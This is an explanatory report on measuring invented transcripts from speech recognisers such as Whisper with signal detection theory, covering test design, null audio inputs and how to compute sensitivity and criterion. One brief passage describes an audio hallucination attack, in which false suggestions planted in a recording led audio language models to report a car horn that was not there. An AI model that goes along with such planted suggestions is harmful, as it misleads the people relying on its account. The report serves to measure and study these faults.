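# Invented output on empty or noisy inputs, measured with signal detection theory

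## Two kinds of error, and two reasons for making them

Invented output is content that an automatic system produces without support in its input. Speech recognisers (programs that turn recorded speech into text), image models and language models all produce it. It is easiest to spot when the system receives a null input, which contains nothing to report, such as audio without speech, a blank image or a document that the user forgot to attach. Engineers usually call invented output hallucination. Some authors prefer confabulation, the neurologists' word for false memories that a patient believes.

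Suppose a recogniser receives ten seconds of audio from an empty room and returns the sentence "Thank you all for coming today." Nobody spoke, so a strong accent or a bad microphone cannot explain the mistake. To measure this fault, we can gather a few hundred such recordings and calculate the share for which the recogniser writes anything at all, called the invention rate. We learn very little from this rate alone. A program that returns no text for any recording, including those with speech, has the best possible invention rate, zero. A program that ignores the audio and prints a stock sentence for a random tenth of recordings has an invention rate of 10 per cent, which could look respectable in a table of results.

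To judge either program, a tester also has to know what it does when somebody speaks. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertain evidence, combines the results from inputs with and without speech. It also separates two explanations of invented output that call for different fixes. The system may be unable to tell an empty input from a real one, or it may tell them apart fairly well but respond too readily.

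### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detection test mixes signal trials, which contain the thing to be reported, such as speech in a recording, with noise trials, which don't. ("Noise" is a technical term here, and a noise trial can be quiet.) On each trial the system either responds with content or returns nothing, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | System responds | System does not respond |
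|---|---|---|
| Signal trial | Hit | Miss |
| Noise trial | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Some authors call a miss a false rejection or a false abstention. The two rates in each row add up to one, so a system that hits on 90 per cent of signal trials must miss on the other 10 per cent. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA therefore describe the whole test. The invention rate is the same as FA. The blank-page program has a perfect FA of zero, but its H is also zero.

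A hit means only that the system responded when there was something to respond to. A recogniser that transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" still scores a hit. Detection theory doesn't measure errors of this kind, so they need a separate measure, usually a count of wrong words.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence, on a single scale, that a signal is present. In a machine the evidence might be an internal score, and in a person it is the strength of an impression. The amount varies even between trials of the same type. Plotted over many trials, the evidence from noise trials forms a bell-shaped curve around a low value, and the evidence from signal trials forms another around a higher one. The two curves overlap because the hum of a fan sometimes resembles a vowel and a mumbled word sometimes resembles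 a fan.

The system responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise curve above it. Because the curves overlap, no threshold removes both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Bentall and Varese, in *Psychotic Hallucinations*, illustrate a low threshold with a cold war radar operator who watches a noisy screen and believes that the enemy may attack at any moment. The operator will catch more real aircraft but also scramble jets more often when nothing is there.

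A high false-alarm rate can therefore have two causes. If the curves overlap almost completely, the system has poor sensitivity, and only better evidence will help. If the curves are well separated but the threshold is far to the left, the system has a liberal criterion, and moving the threshold to the right will reduce false alarms but lose some hits.

Sensitivity, written d' and read "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

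d' = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the two centres:

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which that proportion of the distribution lies. Half the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

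Both formulas follow from the picture. The noise curve is centred at 0 and the signal curve at d', both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is t. The share of the noise curve above t is FA, so t = −z(FA). The share of the signal curve above t is H, so d' − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives the formula for d'. Subtracting the midpoint between the curves, d'/2, from t gives the formula for c.

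A d' of 0 means the system responds equally often to both kinds of trial, as the random printer of stock sentences does. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d' of 1 corresponds to about 69 per cent correct on each kind of trial, and a d' of 2 to about 84 per cent. A negative c means the system responds readily, and a positive c means it needs stronger evidence to respond. Neither formula works when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so testers apply a small correction.

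### Two recognisers with different invention rates

The table compares two imaginary recognisers. System A responds on 90 per cent of recordings with speech and 40 per cent of recordings without it. For System B, the rates are 70 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. These rates are invented, and the calculations are the author's own and assume normal curves of equal width. The last row shows the program that prints a stock sentence on a random tenth of recordings.

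| System | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 | −1.04 | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Random printer | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.28 | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |

A ranking by invention rate would put the random printer first, B second and A a distant third. But the d' values show that A and B separate speech from its absence almost equally well, while the random printer does not separate them at all. A and B differ in their criterion, with A responding on weaker evidence than B.

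Because A and B have nearly equal d' values, raising A's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell from 40 to 15 per cent would lower its hit rate to about 69 per cent, within a percentage point or so of B's. A customer who replaced A with B to get rid of invented sentences would therefore get roughly the same result as from a stricter setting on A, if A has one. The switch would also lose more speech. Out of 1,000 recordings in which someone talks, A at its original threshold returns nothing for 100 and B returns nothing for 300. A recogniser that combined A's 90 per cent hit rate with B's 15 per cent false-alarm rate would be better than either, with a d' of about 2.32.

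Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the pair of measures. When a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of trial, a system with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 is right on 84 per cent of trials, while one with rates of 0.98 and 0.50 is right on 74 per cent. Both have a d' of about 2, and the ten-point gap comes from the second system's liberal criterion.

The assumption of equal width may not hold. If the evidence varies more across speech recordings than across silent ones, d' computed from a single pair of rates will change with the threshold, and two systems could have the same d' by accident. Comparing ROC curves, which plot each system's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at several thresholds, avoids this problem.

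### Where the theory came from

The idea that errors reveal something about perception goes back to the German psychologist Gustav Fechner. In 1860 he proposed that how heavy a weight feels varies randomly from one lift to the next, much as repeated physical measurements do. On this view, when a person sometimes judges an 18-gram weight heavier than a 20-gram one, the lighter weight felt heavier that time, and the person was not guessing. The frequency of such mistakes shows how far apart the two sensations are on average.

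Detection theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statisticians and perception researchers developed similar methods. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to visual detection in 1954, using tasks in which an observer sees one stimulus at a time and answers yes or no. David Green and Swets set the theory out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Rival threshold theories held that a stimulus either registers or doesn't, and that a false alarm is a guess. Detection theory treats a false alarm as a response to evidence that happened to be strong. From the 1970s onward, researchers in diagnostic medicine adopted the same methods to judge how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones.

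### People who hear words in noise

One line of this research is unusually similar to the example of the recogniser in the empty room. Psychologists had proposed that people who hear voices mistake their own inner speech for something outside them. In *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*, Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991) reason that, if so, hallucinating people in a detection test should be readier than others to report an external sound, but no worse at distinguishing sound from its absence. In the terms above, their c should be lower and their d' the same.

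Bentall and Slade (1985), in *Reality testing and auditory hallucinations*, tested the prediction twice. Participants listened to white noise, a hiss like a badly tuned radio, which sometimes contained a voice, and indicated when they believed they heard one. The first experiment compared students who scored high and low on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucination. The second compared schizophrenic patients who hallucinated with those who did not. In both experiments, the groups differed in bias, psychologists' usual word for the criterion, but not in sensitivity. Laloyaux, Hirnstein and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false auditory perceptions using speech frequencies and semantic priming*, add that among the patients the bias rose with the severity of the hallucinations.

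The 1991 study tested the same question through memory. Participants answered clues such as a category and a first letter, and also heard the experimenter read out word pairs. A week later they had to say whether each word on a list was their own answer, the experimenter's word or new. The hallucinating patients were no less accurate overall than patients with delusions who had never hallucinated, but they attributed 26 per cent of their own difficult answers to the experimenter, compared with 10 per cent for the other patients and 8 per cent for healthy participants.

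Later work has confirmed the finding about bias far more firmly than the finding about sensitivity. In *Hearing a voice in the noise* (2008), Vercammen, de Haan and Aleman asked patients whether a spoken word matched one they had just heard in noise. Patients who hallucinated showed some sign of a liberal bias, but they were also more sensitive to speech than patients who did not, and both groups were less sensitive than healthy people. *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), a preregistered study by Moseley and colleagues, tested 1,394 people at eleven sites and online. According to Laloyaux and colleagues, people who reported more hallucinatory experiences had more false alarms and a more liberal criterion, but the results on sensitivity were inconclusive.

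The most recent pooled estimate comes from *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026), which combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, g, where 1 is a gap of one standard deviation between groups. The pooled g for the criterion was −0.56 (95% confidence interval −0.84 to −0.28), so hallucination was associated with a greater readiness to report a signal. The value was −0.88 in patients and −0.43 in people without a diagnosis. The overall effect was smaller than in an earlier review, *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013), which pooled three kinds of task.

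On sensitivity, Medcalf-Bell and colleagues found a small deficit in hallucination-prone people without a diagnosis (g = −0.17). They found none in patients, whose estimate was in the opposite direction (0.37) with an interval that reached zero. This casts a little doubt on the clear-cut result of 1985. By the author's own calculation, a two-group study would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The five patient studies had 210 participants in total. Finding no significant difference in sensitivity in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity is equal, and the same caution applies to a test of software with a few dozen recordings.

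The size of the bias also varied between studies. Medcalf-Bell and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall between −1.40 and 0.27, a range that includes effects in the opposite direction. Much of the variation came from two outlying studies and from those with small groups. Without these studies, the pooled effect was −0.39, and a new study was unlikely to find an effect in the opposite direction. Another problem was that only one of the patient studies had published its hit and false-alarm rates.

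Experimenters can also shift the criterion on purpose. In *The effect of auditory verbal imagery on signal detection in hallucination-prone individuals* (2016), Moseley, Smailes and colleagues asked listeners to imagine speech during the task. Those prone to hallucination became readier to report a voice, whether or not there was one. Laloyaux and colleagues varied expectation instead. They played 140 Norwegian sentences to 52 healthy people, with the last word either covered by noise or replaced by it. Half the sentences had a highly predictable ending ("Bees gather nectar to make honey") and half did not ("The robber stole books"). Half the noises contained the frequencies of human speech. Hallucination-prone listeners had a more liberal criterion than the others only when the ending was predictable and the noise was speech-like. Their sensitivity was also poorer in that condition. One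 manipulation can evidently change both criterion and sensitivity, which is a good reason to compute both every time.

The cause of a bias cannot be determined from c alone. Tsakanikos and Reed (2005) point out that a liberal bias need not mean that anyone heard a false voice, since some participants may be more willing to say yes when a task forces a choice. Hit and false-alarm rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations. If something adds the same amount of evidence to every trial, both curves shift to the right past a fixed threshold, and the rates change exactly as they would if the threshold had moved left. Likewise, a recogniser's negative c could come from a lax decision rule or from an internal score that runs high on every input. An engineer can sometimes find out which by inspecting the score.

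### From listeners to language models

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, May 2026) applies the distinction to language models. The paper proposes measuring the behavioural tendencies of AI systems with the tools of mathematical psychology, including detection theory. For any question, a model either has enough evidence to justify an answer or does not, and it either asserts something or abstains. Hallucination is then a false alarm, and excessive abstention is a miss. A model may invent an answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin class as a failure of sensitivity, or because its threshold for asserting anything is too low.

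They also warn against treating a model's own words as a measurement. A model can learn to write "I may be wrong" and still assert things as often as before. The criterion has to be estimated from the model's behavior across many trials that vary the wording of the questions and the available evidence. They place this test under "calibration", one of eight dimensions in a profile they call the Machine Mindprint, and ask that every dimension be reported with a confidence interval and the domain in which it holds.

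*Machine Psychometrics* presents a framework, not an experiment. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin argue that the two failures are distinct and that testers should measure them separately, but they do not show how often either occurs in any particular model.

The scheme is also harder to apply to ordinary questions than to the white-noise experiments, where the experimenter knows which trials contain a voice. A factual question may have an answer that the model never learned, and it is unclear whether such a trial counts as signal or noise. If the tester labels it signal because an answer exists, a fabricated reply scores as a hit. To label it noise because the model lacks the knowledge, the tester must first find out what the model knows. Null inputs avoid this problem because the tester determines the label when making the input. For example, a recording of an empty room contains no speech,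 whichever recogniser receives it.

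## Building a test from audio without speech

A recording of an empty room is easy to label, but a tester still has to decide which empty recordings to use, which speech recordings to compare them with and what to count as a response. These decisions matter, as published invention rates for the speech recogniser Whisper on a single collection of sounds range from 21 to 100 per cent. OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 for anyone to download, and most research on invented speech concerns it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of one version, large-v3, at roughly 4.6 million a month.

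### How Whisper turns sound into text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The program processes 30 seconds of sound at a time and pads anything shorter. It converts each segment into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into a long list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses these numbers and the text so far to write the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" because it predicts a likely next token, as the model behind a chatbot does, but also uses the sound to make the prediction.

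Before any words, the decoder predicts which language it is about to transcribe, or else a special marker for "no speech". The training data included segments without speech for this purpose. The probability that the decoder gives to the marker is the no-speech probability. Radford and colleagues found that this number alone did not reliably pick out empty segments, so they combined it with the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript, which measures how predictable the text was to the decoder. A value of 0 means certainty, and −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent per token. By default, Whisper discards the text of a segment only if

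no-speech probability > 0.6 **and** average log-probability < −1

Text therefore survives if it passes either half of the rule. For example, a segment with a no-speech probability of 0.9 keeps its invented sentence if the average log-probability is −0.4. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that inventions often pass both halves, because the decoder writes them with high confidence while the no-speech probability stays low. Stock phrases probably get high confidence scores, since "watching" is easy to predict after "thanks for".

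Radford and colleagues tested the rule on recordings of speech. Adding it lowered the average word error rate from 10.6 to 10.2 per cent across seven sets of long recordings. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If nobody speaks, the divisor is zero, so this standard measure of speech recognition is undefined for audio without speech.

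Bayes' rule shows why a decoder of this kind writes fluent text when the sound contains no words:

P(word | sound, earlier words) ∝ P(sound | word, earlier words) × P(word | earlier words)

The first factor on the right is how well a word would explain the sound, and the second is how likely the word was beforehand. Clear speech makes the first factor large for one word and tiny for the rest. A fan's hum fits every word about equally badly, so the first factor makes little difference and the most likely word is the one that was most likely beforehand. A network that learns to predict transcripts from sound, as Whisper does, will approximate the result of this multiplication without carrying it out explicitly.

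Aparin and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation. Nobody checked Whisper's training transcripts by hand, so stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with arbitrary text. Whisper may have learned to link the two, which would partly explain why it invents phrases when given noise.

Both the encoder and the decoder seem to be involved. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) traced over 75 per cent of large-v3's inventions on a set of city sounds to three of the decoder's 20 attention heads, which control which earlier tokens affect the next one. Aparin and colleagues could partly predict from the encoder's numbers alone which clips without speech would lead the model to produce text. Given one clip that did and one that did not, their simplest classifier ranked the pair correctly about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

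### Choosing the noise trials

The purest null input is digital silence, a file of zeros, but no microphone produces it. Room tone, the faint hiss and hum of a quiet room, is closer to what a microphone records during a pause in conversation. Music and environmental sounds such as engines or rain resemble speech more, and are harder to label because a voice may be hidden among them.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and 9,301 were artificial noise or silence. The team used the collections' labels to remove anything that might contain a human voice, including all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumentals. Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 of the files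 (40.3 per cent).

Whisper often invented the same phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8 per cent of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another 10.3 per cent, followed by "so", "thank you for watching" and "the". The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Barański and colleagues attribute this repetition to Whisper's training on video transcripts, which would also explain "subtitles by the amara org community". But about 40,000 outputs appeared only once each, and together they made up a third of all inventions. Some were obscene or threatening.

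The kind of sound made a modest difference. Among 8,272 ten-second clips from AudioSet, the rate of invented text ranged from 31 per cent for background sounds to 49 per cent for sounds with an ambiguous source. Clip length mattered more. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to set lengths, Whisper invented text for 52.1 per cent of them at one second, 11.6 per cent at ten seconds, 27.4 per cent at 20 and 62.3 per cent at 30. The low rate at ten seconds does not hold generally, since the ten-second AudioSet clips led to invented text about 41 per cent of the time (an average of the category figures, calculated for this report). The 200 recordings were also unusually likely to trigger invented text, with a rate of 70.5 per cent at their original lengths. But changing the length of the same recordings changed the rate more than fivefold, so a tester should give the noise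 trials and signal trials the same spread of lengths.

Trimming the audio also changed the invented text. At every length, fewer than a third of the inventions matched Whisper's output for the original file. This is evidence against Whisper having learned a particular phrase for a particular sound, and fits better with the decoder defaulting to likely text.

Zolkepli built a benchmark of 11,852 clips in eight groups. Three groups contain no speech, and the table gives the percentage of clips in each of the three for which OpenAI's models output words. Turbo is a faster version of large-v3 with four decoder layers instead of 32.

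| Arm | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Music | 600 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Environmental sound | 1,168 | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 |

The room-tone arm is too small to rank the models. It has 42 clips, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and large-v3 and turbo differ by one clip, 26 against 25. Zolkepli made the clips by combining six levels of background noise with seven durations, so they are not a random sample. If they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for large-v3 would run from about 47 to 75 per cent, by the author's calculation. The music arm's labels do not record whether a track has vocals, so some of the "invented" words could be lyrics. Zolkepli recommends relying on the environmental sounds where the two arms disagree.

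Pooling the arms hides these differences and requires another arbitrary choice, how to weight them. For large-v3, the combined rate is 83 per cent if each arm has equal weight and 92 per cent if each clip does (again the author's own calculation).

The choice of sounds can reverse the ranking of two models. On UrbanSound8K, 8,732 clips of city noise, Aparin and colleagues found that the rate of invented output was 67 per cent for Whisper's small model and 96 per cent for large-v3. On FSD50K, a more general collection of sounds, the small model was worse, at 82 per cent against 75. The better choice may therefore depend on where the model will be used, such as on a noisy street or in a kitchen.

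Testers can also look for null inputs in ordinary recordings. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and kept those where the model obviously failed, either by writing six or more identical tokens in a row or by writing words where a voice activity detector found no speech. These made up 54.70 per cent of the AudioSet clips, but only 2.94 per cent of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.41 per cent of clips from GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube) and 0.01 per cent (one clip) of those from a collection of curated read speech.

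If large-v3 writes words over nearly every clip without speech, these yields mainly reflect how many such clips each collection contains. They are not false-alarm rates, because most of the collections consist largely of speech. GigaSpeech draws on much the same kind of material as AudioSet, but its compilers kept only the stretches where people talk, which removed most of the opportunities for false alarms. A researcher who tested Whisper only on collections trimmed to speech would conclude that it hardly ever invents anything.

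Clips found this way are awkward to reuse. Zolkepli reports that all three OpenAI models wrote words on essentially all of 4,421 real clips in which the detector found no speech. For large-v3 this result is close to circular, since many of the clips were included because large-v3 had written words over them. The result is more informative about the other two models, but the clips were still selected for being difficult.

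### Choosing the signal trials

Clear speech makes a poor set of signal trials on its own, because Whisper almost never misses it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Whisper's no-speech filter rejected one of the 2,620 clips (0.04 per cent) in the easier test set and none in the harder set. With a hit rate this close to 1, d' depends on one or two clips and on the correction for extreme rates, so the test needs speech that a recogniser could plausibly miss.

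The usual way to make some is to add noise in measured amounts. Engineers express the amount as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 decibels it has ten times the power, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. To reach a target ratio, the tester measures the average power of the speech, Pₛ, and of the noise, Pₙ, multiplies the noise waveform by √(Pₛ / (Pₙ × 10^(SNR/10))) and adds it to the speech. Radford and colleagues did this separately for each clip, so a quiet speaker got quieter noise. They used both white noise and pub chatter. Pub chatter is risky in a detection test because even indistinct chatter is a kind of speech.

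Each noisy speech clip should be paired with a noise trial that has the same noise at the same volume but no speech. Otherwise a recogniser could separate the two groups by loudness or type of background, and the test would overstate the recogniser's sensitivity to speech. Zolkepli, who mixed 1,200 clips at five ratios, notes that artificial mixtures lack the Lombard effect, people's tendency to change how they speak when it is noisy. Zolkepli's benchmark also has no telephone audio.

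Speech with long gaps also makes a useful trial. Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly, about ten seconds long on average, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected inventions in 0.3 per cent of files with one second of added sound, 11.9 per cent with ten seconds, 27.8 per cent with 20 and 44.5 per cent with 30. Laying noise over the speech as well made little difference. Added silence led to inventions nearly as often as added sound, at 17.1 per cent overall against 21.1 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because the team counted only repetitive loops and phrases from a list of common inventions.

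The rate rose noticeably once a file passed 30 seconds, when Whisper has to start a second segment. If that segment contains no speech, the file combines a signal trial and a noise trial. A tester who checks only whether the whole file produced text will record a hit and overlook the invented sentence at the end. Scoring each segment separately avoids this.

The signal trials must also include the phrases that the recogniser tends to invent. Suppose a developer programs Whisper to delete "thank you" and "thanks for watching" whenever either is the whole output. That would cut the 40.3 per cent rate in Barański and colleagues' test to about 26 per cent (author's calculation). If no signal trial consists only of one of these phrases, the hit rate will not change and d' will rise, even though the recogniser is no better at telling speech from noise. But patients and witnesses do say "thank you"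 on its own, and the recogniser would delete it.

Zolkepli dealt with this by merging published lists of phrases Whisper had invented into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, then having synthetic voices read out those that researchers had seen at least twice. The resulting test set has 6,267 clips in 83 languages. Each clip comes in three versions, one on its own, one with two seconds of digital silence on either side, and one with two seconds of room tone on either side. Large-v3 recovered 69.8 per cent of the phrases on their own and 68.5 per cent with room tone. For phrases on their own, large-v2 recovered 63.6 per cent and turbo 68.0 per cent.

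These scores somewhat overstate how well large-v3 performs, because Zolkepli used that model to filter out unclear synthetic recordings. A garbled phrase also counts as a failure here, so the scores aren't hit rates. To compute d', a tester would need the share of these clips for which the model wrote any words.

The same reasoning applies to repetition. Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop, so a developer might delete repeated words, even ones that somebody said. Zolkepli therefore included 1,440 clips in which a word or other unit recurs a known number of times. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, turbo wrote at least 18 times too many repeats, while large-v3 had the right number at the same cut-off. The remaining arms contain 4,694 clips of ordinary Malaysian speech, 88 phrases spoken in isolation and 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech.

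### Deciding what counts as a response

Whisper often outputs a lone full stop when the audio contains no speech. If that counts as a response, all three OpenAI models have a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent on all of Zolkepli's arms without speech. If only output containing words counts, large-v3's rate on room tone is 61.9 per cent. *AURA* (2026), a paper on editing Whisper's internal activity, reports a similar gap. On UrbanSound8K, large-v3's rate was 98.00 per cent for raw output and 89.18 per cent after text normalisation, which removes differences of punctuation and formatting. Counting only output that contains words is more sensible for most purposes, since a stray full stop is unlikely to mislead a reader.

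Rejection rules make an even bigger difference. The table compares published rates for large-v3 on the same two collections, as percentages.

| Test | What counts as a response | UrbanSound8K | FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | Any output | – | 100 |
| Zolkepli | Output with words | – | 89.9 |
| *AURA* | Any output | 98.0 | – |
| *AURA* | Output left after normalisation | 89.2 | – |
| Aparin and colleagues | A segment that passes the two-part rule | 96.0 | 73.6 |
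| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left when the no-speech probability is 0.6 or less | 76.1 | 21.4 |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded text whenever the no-speech probability exceeded 0.6, even when the decoder was confident. This is stricter than the two-part default, which partly explains their lower rates. The teams also selected different clips from FSD50K when they removed voices. The lowest figure is uncertain because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give exactly the same rate, 21.35 per cent, for Whisper's small model, which could be a copying error.

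In Zolkepli's runs the models produced output for every clip, so the rejection rule was probably not in use. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, does not offer Whisper's thresholds, so some customers would also run the models without the rule. A tester should therefore use the same software and settings as the people who will rely on the transcripts.

Some outputs are hard to classify. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". Nobody spoke, but the text has some support in the recording, unlike "the train is coming up", which Whisper wrote for a car horn. "Dog" might be welcome in subtitles for deaf viewers, which often name sounds, but it would be an error in a medical record. The tester should decide how to classify such descriptions before looking at the results, and could report them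 separately.

The definition of what counts as output must be the same for trials with and without speech. For example, if a transcript containing only a full stop is not counted as a false alarm on audio without speech, it cannot be counted as a hit on audio with speech.

### Recognisers other than Whisper

Many newer recognisers connect an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. The model's stronger predictions about likely wording might lead to more invented output. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared five of these systems with three versions of Whisper and with wav2vec2, an older recogniser that has no language model. In one condition, they blanked out 30 per cent of the audio in about 26,000 clips and counted the extra words in the transcripts.

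Whisper's small model inserted 51,797 words, 86 per cent of them in repetitive loops, and large-v3 inserted 10,365. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which contains a large language model, inserted 1,353, but two versions of Granite-Speech, which also contain one, inserted 7,689 and 10,187. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that audio compression matters more than the language model, since Granite-Speech compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the language model and Qwen3-ASR does not. They acknowledge that the systems also had different training data.

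Qwen3-ASR's word error rate in this condition was 33.9 per cent, against 36.8 per cent for large-v3. A system that left out most of the words would have scored far worse, so such omissions do not explain Qwen3-ASR's low count. Because every clip contained speech, the experiment cannot supply a false-alarm rate for any of the nine models. Running them on Zolkepli's environmental sounds would be an easy way to get one.

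A test of recognisers built on language models should also include spoken commands among the signal trials. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists "instruction execution" among the faults of these systems, along with unintended translation, unsupported repetition and large deletions. If a speaker says "write a short poem" and the system writes a poem, the response still counts as a hit, and the fault appears only in the word error rate.

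Recognisers without a Whisper-style decoder can also produce output that does not reflect the audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied two such systems and found that bypassing the last encoder block changed the output for nearly every utterance, while bypassing middle blocks had little effect. They describe this as a precondition for invented output. Because they disabled part of the network, the experiment does not show how often an intact network invents text.

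When an audio-capable language model answers questions about a recording, whether a trial contains a signal depends on the question. A clip full of speech is a noise trial for "When does the car horn sound?" if it has no horn. In an example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a voice in the recording wonders aloud whether a car horn has just sounded. There was no horn, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro placed one between 0:08 and 0:12. Another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, accepted false suggestions of this kind 28 per cent of the time in one condition when they came as text, and 95 per cent when they were part of the audio. These are false-alarm rates. To find out whether the model can hear a horn at all, a tester would also need signal trials with the same voice, the same question and a real horn.

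## Computing sensitivity and criterion from test results

Once the trials are labeled and the tester has decided what counts as a response, d' and c can be computed in a few lines of a spreadsheet. It takes longer to determine how far to trust the values, because they depend on the size of the test and on assumptions that can't be checked with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate.

### From four counts to two measures

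Suppose a tester plays a recogniser 200 clips of speech in background noise and 200 clips of the same noise without speech. The recogniser writes words for 180 of the speech clips and 60 of the others. (These counts are invented, and the calculations from them are the author's own.)

| | Words | No words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 180 hits | 20 misses | 200 |
| No speech | 60 false alarms | 140 correct rejections | 200 |

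To get the two rates, the tester adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to each total:

H = (180 + 0.5) / (200 + 1) = 0.898

FA = (60 + 0.5) / (200 + 1) = 0.301

These additions are the log-linear correction. The function z is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in the statistics program R. It gives 1.270 for H and −0.522 for FA, so

d' = 1.270 − (−0.522) = 1.792

c = −(1.270 − 0.522) / 2 = −0.374

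This recogniser separates speech from noise moderately well and responds rather readily.

The correction makes little difference to d' here, which would be 1.81 without it. It matters when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that advocates of the correction apply it to every result, extreme or not. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate.

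Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules on simulated experiments with a known true d'. The log-linear rule usually came closer. Its average estimate was always a little too low, while the other rule's could be too high or too low. Errors grew quickly when the simulated observer said yes to almost everything. With a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95 per cent, the other rule gave an average d' of 0.56 in tests of 100 trials and 0.95 in tests of 400.

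Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, prefer the alternative rule, partly because they doubt that such lax criteria are realistic. Their doubt may be fair for human observers, but Whisper large-v3 wrote words for nearly all of Zolkepli's music clips, so Hautus's extreme cases are ordinary for a speech recogniser.

Neither rule can make up for a test that is too easy. If a recogniser wrote words for all of 100 speech clips and for 30 of 100 clips without speech, the corrected d' would be 3.10. With 1,000 clips of each kind and the same percentages, it would be 3.81, solely because the test is larger.

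Published values of c also need careful reading. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of every value. The meaning also depends on which response counts as "yes". In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measure how well 13 language models tell unsafe requests from safe ones. They count a refusal as "yes", so a low c in their results means that a model refuses readily.

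### How uncertain the results are

Another 400 clips would give slightly different numbers. The usual approximation for the variance of d' is

variance ≈ H(1 − H) / (Nₛ φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (Nₙ φ(z(FA))²)

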